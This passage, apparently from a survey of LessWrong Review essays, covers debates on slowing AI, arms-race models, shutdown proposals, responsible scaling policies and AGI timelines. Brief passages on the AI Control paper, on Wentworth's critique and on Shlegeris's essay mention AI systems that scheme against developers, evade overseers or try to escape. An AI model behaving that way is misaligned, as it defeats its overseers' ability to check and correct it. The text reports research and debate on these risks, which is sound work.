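In the top row, you do better by building whether or not your rival builds, which is a true arms race. In the bottom row, you do better by not building, whatever your rival does. In the middle row, you do better by copying your rival, so if neither of you is building, neither has a reason to start. With these numbers, the game is a true arms race only when the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent, and above 90 per cent you always do better by not building. Grace admitted that she had made the numbers up. The loss from human extinction, for example, is far more than ten times the price of building an AI, and with a larger loss the true arms race would end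 at a lower chance of destruction.

She also tried a more realistic model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work also helps the other. In one case, unsafe AI had only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and the rival was putting all its effort into speed. A side's best policy was still to put everything into safety and let the rival win, because a safer win for the rival was better than an unsafe win for itself. Her models make it hard to assume that racing is wise, though they do not prove the case for slowing down.

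### Cooperation, feasibility and time

Many people in AI safety also worried that calls for a slowdown would turn AI companies against them. Grace quoted the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses like new technology. He thought the attempt would also make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. Grace replied that most AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that a typical respondent in a survey of them put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent. She conceded that AI researchers might well retaliate, but argued that this would not mean safety advocates were betraying them. She added that people outside the AI safety community could make the case for a slowdown instead.

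Grace guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI labs would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she had little evidence for this. She also didn't think regulators needed to understand AI well, because clumsy rules slow industries down all the time. She had found it easy to talk to strangers about the danger, including a driver in Santiago and a makeup artist at Sephora.

A self-review of "Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety", another 2022 post, which came 103rd, offers some support. The author had since spoken to lawmakers and journalists and found people much more receptive than before, though most still didn't change what they did.

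Grace thought delay could be worthwhile even if it gained only a year or two, as Yudkowsky claimed. One year gives people eight billion more person-years to improve matters, and politics and public opinion can change quickly, as they did in February 2020. She also doubted the estimate, since regulation and public distaste often hold technologies back for much longer.

Grace had less to say to people who think that faster progress now is safer. One of their arguments is that safety research may work best on advanced systems, so it would be better to save any delay for later. She found this and similar arguments plausible, but thought each could go either way and did not try to settle them. Shah objected that a slowdown could make a takeover easier by creating an "overhang". While developers hold back, computing power keeps improving, so the next system they build can be a larger and more sudden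 advance. Another commenter thought Grace had mostly shown that AI policy in general was worthwhile, which is easier to defend than slowing AI down. Grace tentatively favoured slowing down, but her main point was that people should think about it.

### What reviewers said about slowing down

In December, RobertM (2023) reported in *The LessWrong 2022 Review* that Grace's essay was 9th in the preliminary vote. It finished 4th, but a rise of five places could easily be chance.

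The most detailed review came from someone who had read a draft of the essay and been hesitant about its central proposal. He believed the essay had been very influential, because he and many others had started to pursue a slowdown around the time it appeared. He agreed with most of its arguments and called it one of the most important posts of 2022. But what he had seen since had partly vindicated his hesitation. He wrote that technological progress has been the main source of human success, so the case for stopping any technology has to be very strong. The arguments that were winning support against AI were about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to romantic relationships, and anyone who accepted them would also have to oppose many other technologies. He thought it might be worthwhile to ally with people who made these arguments, but feared it would distort his own side's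 thinking.

This is a criticism of the movement more than of the essay, but it bears on Grace's claim that public dislike can slow a technology even when the public misunderstands it. The reviewer worried about what a campaign based on that principle would do to the people running it.

A second reviewer recalled telling Yudkowsky in 2021 that he wished dangerous research could become embarrassing. Yudkowsky replied that human psychology didn't work that way. The reviewer now disagreed, because genetically engineering people already carries that kind of stigma, though it could easily have seemed exciting. A third reviewer wrote a couple of sentences just so the essay could go to a vote.

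Grace's influence is hard to separate from the effect of other events, because she published three weeks after ChatGPT came out and calls for a pause or a shutdown followed within months. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls her essay seminal and says support for slowing down has grown since it appeared. Voters in January 2024 knew how popular the idea had become, and some may have voted for the essay because she raised the idea early.

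### Other ways to hold AI back

A member who writes as lc had raised the idea before Grace, in the April 2022 post "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like". He compared the problem with Israel's long effort to delay Iran's nuclear programme, and asked why people who expected AI to kill everyone did so little to hinder the companies developing it. The post received 679 karma, the third-highest total of any 2022 post and more than Grace's 551, but ranked only 29th in the Review. A reviewer called its point blindingly obvious and gave it credit for making that point before Yudkowsky's shutdown article in *TIME*. The reviews don't explain why it ranked below Grace's essay, but voters may have preferred hers as a reference because it is much longer and answers many more objections.

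Four other essays dealt with the conduct of AI companies or with cooperation among them:

- Yudkowsky's "Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects" came 6th. It describes what a responsible project would need, including trustworthy leadership, strong security and a commitment to the common good. Its reviewer had learned more about AI risk from it than from any other single document, because it dealt with a concrete organisation.
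- "Safetywashing" came 20th. One reviewer had used the word at least every week or two for a year. Another thought the behaviour was real and entirely predictable, and that the post did not prepare readers for how complicated actual cases would be.
- Critch's "'Pivotal Act' Intentions" came 88th. He argued that a company planning to stop all its rivals by force would frighten them into racing harder, and that it should help outside institutions to regulate AI instead.
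- "AI coordination needs clear wins", by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, came 127th. He argued that people who want AI companies to cooperate on hard problems should first build a record of smaller, visible successes.

A reviewer of Critch's essay had once objected that a demonstration of frightening AI was unlikely to make governments act together, since the world had not even banned "gain-of-function" research, which makes viruses more dangerous. Looking back on 2023, the reviewer conceded that events had probably counted against this view. Critch's essay still placed low in the vote, as did Hubinger's, so Grace's 4th place is weak evidence of general enthusiasm for coordination.

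### How much time a slowdown would have to work with

The user porby estimated in "Why I think strong general AI is coming soon" that general AI had an even chance of arriving by about 2030. The essay came only 53rd, but porby's self-review won $200, the top award in the first round of prizes listed in *The LessWrong 2022 Review*. "Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines", which revised Cotra's estimates, came 152nd. Its author used his self-review to withdraw the one prediction that pointed to a later date. He had thought computer hardware was improving more slowly than the traditional rate because he had measured it with a number format that AI developers no longer relied on. It was improving faster with the formats they used.

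The review of "Revisiting algorithmic progress", which came 78th, made the most direct connection between timelines and slowing down. Better algorithms had contributed about as much to AI progress as more computing power and data had. The reviewer pointed out that proposals for a pause nearly always covered only the largest training runs, so researchers could keep improving algorithms during a pause.

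## The 2023 and 2024 Reviews, on shutdown, company policies and government

"AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion", a technical paper, won the 2023 Review, whose results came out in February 2025. It describes ways to get useful work from an AI system that may be trying to evade its overseers. The paper is also relevant to strategy, because such methods matter most if companies use AI they cannot trust. One of its authors wrote in a review that the paper had helped make control one of the main strategies people discuss for handling AI systems that scheme against their developers.

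The researcher John Wentworth thought the strategy addressed the wrong danger. He expected scheming by the first very powerful systems to account for only a small part of the total risk. He worried more that people would ask those systems how to make far more powerful successors safe, and would be unable to check the answer. Arnold did not fully agree with Wentworth, but wrote in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* that the critique had changed his worldview more directly than any other review.

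### Public warnings and a call for a shutdown

The two highest-ranked strategy posts had both reached a much larger audience than LessWrong's. The "Statement on AI Extinction", which came 5th, is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released in May 2023. Its signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not have to agree on how to reduce it.

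Yudkowsky was much more specific in "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", which came 6th. He wrote it for *TIME* in March 2023, after an open letter asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted governments to shut down the large computing clusters, track sales of AI chips, and limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a system, with no exceptions for armed forces. Countries would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike. He also wanted the limit to fall as algorithms improved, which partly answers the objection that researchers could keep making progress during a pause.

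Tamsin Leake made a similar demand in "OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down.", arguing that closing these companies would be best for almost everyone, including their employees. The post came 138th, 132 places below Yudkowsky's essay. That gap is far too large to be chance, and support for a shutdown can't explain it, since both authors wanted one. Yudkowsky's essay was famous, and Leake published nine months later, when the demand was no longer new. Yudkowsky also wanted a ban that applied to everyone, which answered the worry that less careful developers would carry on after the others had stopped.

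### Four, thirteen or forty years

"AI Timelines", which came 9th, is a dialogue from November 2023 in which Habryka asked three forecasters when AI could do 99 per cent of the jobs then done entirely remotely. Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, gave a median of 4 years (about 2027). Cotra's median was 13 years (about 2036), and Ege Erdil, from the research group Epoch, gave a median of 40 years (about 2063).

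A reviewer thought the dialogue had held up well and that most of its disputes were still open, including whether clumsy AI systems that speed up AI research could quickly lead to more general ones. The reviewer had at first expected AI slightly sooner than Cotra did, and had since moved to roughly the geometric mean of her estimate and Kokotajlo's. On the dialogue's figures of 13 years for Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo, that is about seven years.

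Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy extended Cotra's framework to the speed of takeoff in "What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds", which came 12th. In his model, AI automates more and more of the research that improves chips and algorithms, so each advance helps bring about the next. His median estimate was that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. A reviewer called it "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff".

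The main dissent placed much lower, at 108th. In "Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk", the researcher who writes as TsviBT doubted that recent progress showed general AI was close. He added in his self-review that search engines had also hugely increased what computers could do, but few people would have taken them as a sign that general AI was about to arrive.

### Candour and access

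Members also ranked several essays on how AI companies should behave. Arnold's "'Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment' is organizationally hard", which came 32nd, discusses the plan of cautiously using each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Arnold argued that this only works if a company can stop when it lacks good evidence of safety, and that a large organisation finds this discipline very hard to maintain.

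In "Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI", which came 37th, Peter Barnett noted that the leading companies admitted that AI might cause extinction and that they didn't know how to control it. He thought they might still have reasons to go ahead, such as believing that someone less careful would otherwise build AGI first. He wanted them to explain their reasons to the public and policymakers, and to promise to stop if those reasons no longer applied.

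"Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk" took the last of the 50 places in that year's "Best of LessWrong". In this dialogue, one member discusses the 50 to 70 meetings he held with US congressional staff in May and June 2023. In his self-review, he said it was still a useful resource for people who wanted to talk to policymakers, though a lot had changed since. A related essay, "Careless talk on US-China AI competition?", came 141st. Its author criticised how the Center for AI Safety wrote about rivalry between the two countries. He later called the post hasty but stood by its main points.

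### Responsible scaling policies

Four posts about company promises called responsible scaling policies (RSPs) did much worse. In an RSP, a developer states which AI capabilities it can handle safely with its current safeguards, and when it would have to stop deploying or enlarging its models until the safeguards improve. Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023.

"Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy & Long-Term Benefit Trust", the company's announcement, came 152nd. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and Anthropic placed its models at the time at ASL-2. ASL-3 covers models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that show early signs of being able to act autonomously. Anthropic promised to meet safety and security requirements for such models or pause. It had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before training an ASL-3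 model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body that would gradually gain the power to appoint a majority of the company's directors.

Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic and had helped draft the policy, argued for such promises in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), which came 158th. He wrote that developers can already test whether a model *could* do something dangerous if it tried, by training it to do its best at the task, but that nobody yet knows how to test reliably whether it *would* try. Tests of ability are enough while models are too weak to take over, so Hubinger wanted companies to commit to those immediately and openly leave a gap for the tests that researchers had yet to invent.

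He hoped governments would then turn the promises into law. Once models became capable of taking over, a developer would have to show that it understood their inner workings well enough to rule out deception. A developer that couldn't would be legally barred from building larger models and would have to put its resources into understanding the ones it had.

Hubinger thought this was easier to achieve than an immediate pause, because companies give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. He added that governments are good at forcing the last 20 per cent of an industry to accept standards that the other 80 per cent have adopted voluntarily. He repeated his point from "AI coordination needs clear wins" that early successes bring the influence needed for later ones. People who wanted a pause presumably had some condition in mind for ending it, and he urged them to get it written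 into an RSP. Those who wanted a permanent stop could ask for conditions that no company could meet.

Other supporters worried about the effects of a badly designed pause. In *We're not ready* (2023), Karnofsky warned that campaigners might get only a partial pause, which covered only some countries or stopped large training runs while algorithms and hardware kept improving. When it ended, progress might be extraordinarily fast and the international race more intense. Christiano argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that RSPs would help build the procedures and experience that effective regulation needs. He had the impression that most people who knew more about policy agreed.

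### The case against them

Many of the objections appeared in the comments on *RSPs are pauses done right*. One critic feared that demanding concrete commitments would lead people to measure whatever was easy to measure. She compared AI safety with neuroscience, where researchers change the number of green blocks on a screen, record reaction times and brain activity, and publish the results as findings about attention, but still have little idea what attention is. Hubinger replied that he had said clearly which tests didn't exist yet, and that every hopeful story about AI has to assume a solution to some unsolved problem.

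Another commenter thought policymakers would get too favourable an impression of RSPs, because supporters described strong policies that might exist one day, while the actual policy was vague about the most dangerous models. The commenter also argued that supporters tended to call a moratorium unrealistic, and that this made one less likely. Hubinger answered that he was glad people were asking for more, and that he saw good RSPs as the most effective way to bring about a pause.

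A third critic wanted companies to define the higher safety levels immediately, because companies that waited could choose the strictest standard they already expected to meet. Hubinger thought any definition written in 2023 would be too easy to game. The critic also suggested testing companies' sincerity by asking them to commit to a condition outside their control, such as Yudkowsky's approval of a training run. The critic argued that if no company would accept any condition it didn't already expect to satisfy, RSPs were a way to avoid pausing. Hubinger conceded that companies might press ahead when the time came, with regulators' backing, and said this was partly why he wanted more public scrutiny.

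Habryka objected to the name in "What's up with 'Responsible Scaling Policies'?", a dialogue with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that came 176th. He thought the name implied that a company can scale responsibly and that it should normally keep scaling. He also complained that people confused Anthropic's actual document with an ideal version that nobody had written. Greenblatt was more favourable to the policies, though he also had reservations about the name.

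Siméon Campos went further in "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong", which came 210th. In established risk management, an organisation first decides how much risk is acceptable, then looks systematically for everything that could go wrong and estimates how likely and severe each danger is. Campos argued that RSPs left out much of this process and understated the danger. In his self-review he recalled that his critics had promised Anthropic's policy would improve, but he thought the second version was worse and less specific than the first.

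Campos's essay came last of the four, so the low rankings can't mean that voters sided with the critics, though voters didn't clearly side with Anthropic either. The organisers counted 209 posts with positive totals, which suggests that the essay in 210th place scored zero or below. By early 2025, all four posts may have looked like commentary on a document that Anthropic had already replaced.

### Would a company pause alone?

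The most useful review of *RSPs are pauses done right* found it mostly reasonable but thought Hubinger should have said plainly that voluntary promises were unlikely to make a company pause alone for as long as it took to become reasonably safe. The reviewer thought the title might be roughly right about policies that governments enforced but was wrong about voluntary ones. The reviewer also thought events had made the plan look worse, since even Anthropic had not added requirements for ASL-4 well over a year after publishing its policy. If powerful AI was only a few years away, the reviewer saw no likely way to get 80 per cent of companies to adopt good policies, or to get lasting US regulation. Hubinger replied that government action was the second step of his plan and that he could hardly have emphasised it more.

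Anthropic's later revisions to its policy support the reviewer. In the first version, Anthropic stated that danger from other companies' models would not excuse danger from its own, though it allowed exceptions in an extreme emergency, such as reckless scaling by a rogue state. The second version let Anthropic consider weaker safeguards if any other developer had passed or was about to pass a dangerous threshold. Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, led work on a further revision. He accepted that the company had given people the impression it was committed to pausing unilaterally. In an interview, he said it would be wrong for Anthropic to give up its position at the frontier while others went ahead.

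### Power and politics in the 2024 Review

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose report on power-seeking AI Soares had criticised, won the 2024 Review and had six posts in the top 50. His essays that year included a long series on how people should treat AI systems whose values differ from their own, and how hard people should try to control the future. One reviewer voted for every post in the series and praised Carlsmith for conveying both sides of a debate, but disagreed with some of his criticism of Yudkowsky.

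"By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI", by L Rudolf L, dealt more directly with who would hold power. He pointed out that money is surprisingly bad at buying talent today, because talented people are rare and hard to identify, and many care more about their work than about pay. An AI system that can do the same work can be copied for anyone who can afford the computing power. Rich people and institutions would therefore find it much easier to get results, while everyone else would lose the bargaining power of their labour.

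He expected governments to change too. Industrial states needed skilled workers, which gave them good reason to educate their people and give them some freedom. If AI did the work, a state could neglect its citizens without becoming weaker, and even a generous basic income would depend on the state's goodwill. He thought the result could be a society in which nobody was poor but the existing distribution of power became permanent.

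Many commenters discussed whether people should save money before AGI arrives, and one argued that owning a whole planet would not make anyone much happier than owning half of one. In his self-review, the author complained that readers kept missing his point about humanity's loss of influence. A more relevant objection came from a commenter who noted that Google had more money, data and chips than its rivals, and had invented the design behind modern language models, but had still fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic. That is good evidence that capital doesn't guarantee success while talent is scarce, but weaker evidence about a world in which anyone with enough money can copy the best researcher. Another reviewer sided with the author against Scott Alexander, who had more faith in the future generosity of the rich. The reviewer thought such generosity depended on cultural forces that nobody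 could predict.

Other popular strategy posts seem to have missed the final vote because nobody reviewed them. "MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy", in which MIRI said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, received 325 karma and 218 comments but no review. Three posts about OpenAI had the same fate:

- "OpenAI Email Archives", a collection of messages from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and from OpenAI's own blog, had 548 karma, the third-highest total of the year.
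- "Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI" had 291. It tracked which former employees were free to criticise the company, after news that OpenAI had pressed people who left to sign agreements not to.
- "80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board", Arnold's appeal to a careers charity, had 274.

Essays about plans and predictions were more likely to get reviews. "Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines" received two. Buck Shlegeris's essay on whether companies would slow down if they caught their own AI systems trying to escape received one. He doubted they would, because a company could call the evidence ambiguous or point out that its rivals would carry on.

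Posts about legislation attracted less enthusiasm. None of the fifty highest-karma posts of 2024 is about SB 1047, the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed that September, or "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read argument for a US government AI project. One member reviewed a post on regulation after Arnold asked for more reviews, especially critical ones. The reviewer was interested in the subject and found many of the details worthwhile, but judged the post unsuitable for the Review.

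Another reviewer had lost confidence in an essay because of later political events. Its facts were still correct, but the reviewer thought that Ngo and many other members had badly underestimated how hard it would be to keep AI safety from becoming partisan once voters cared about it. The reviewer believed that only deep changes to the electoral system could have prevented this.
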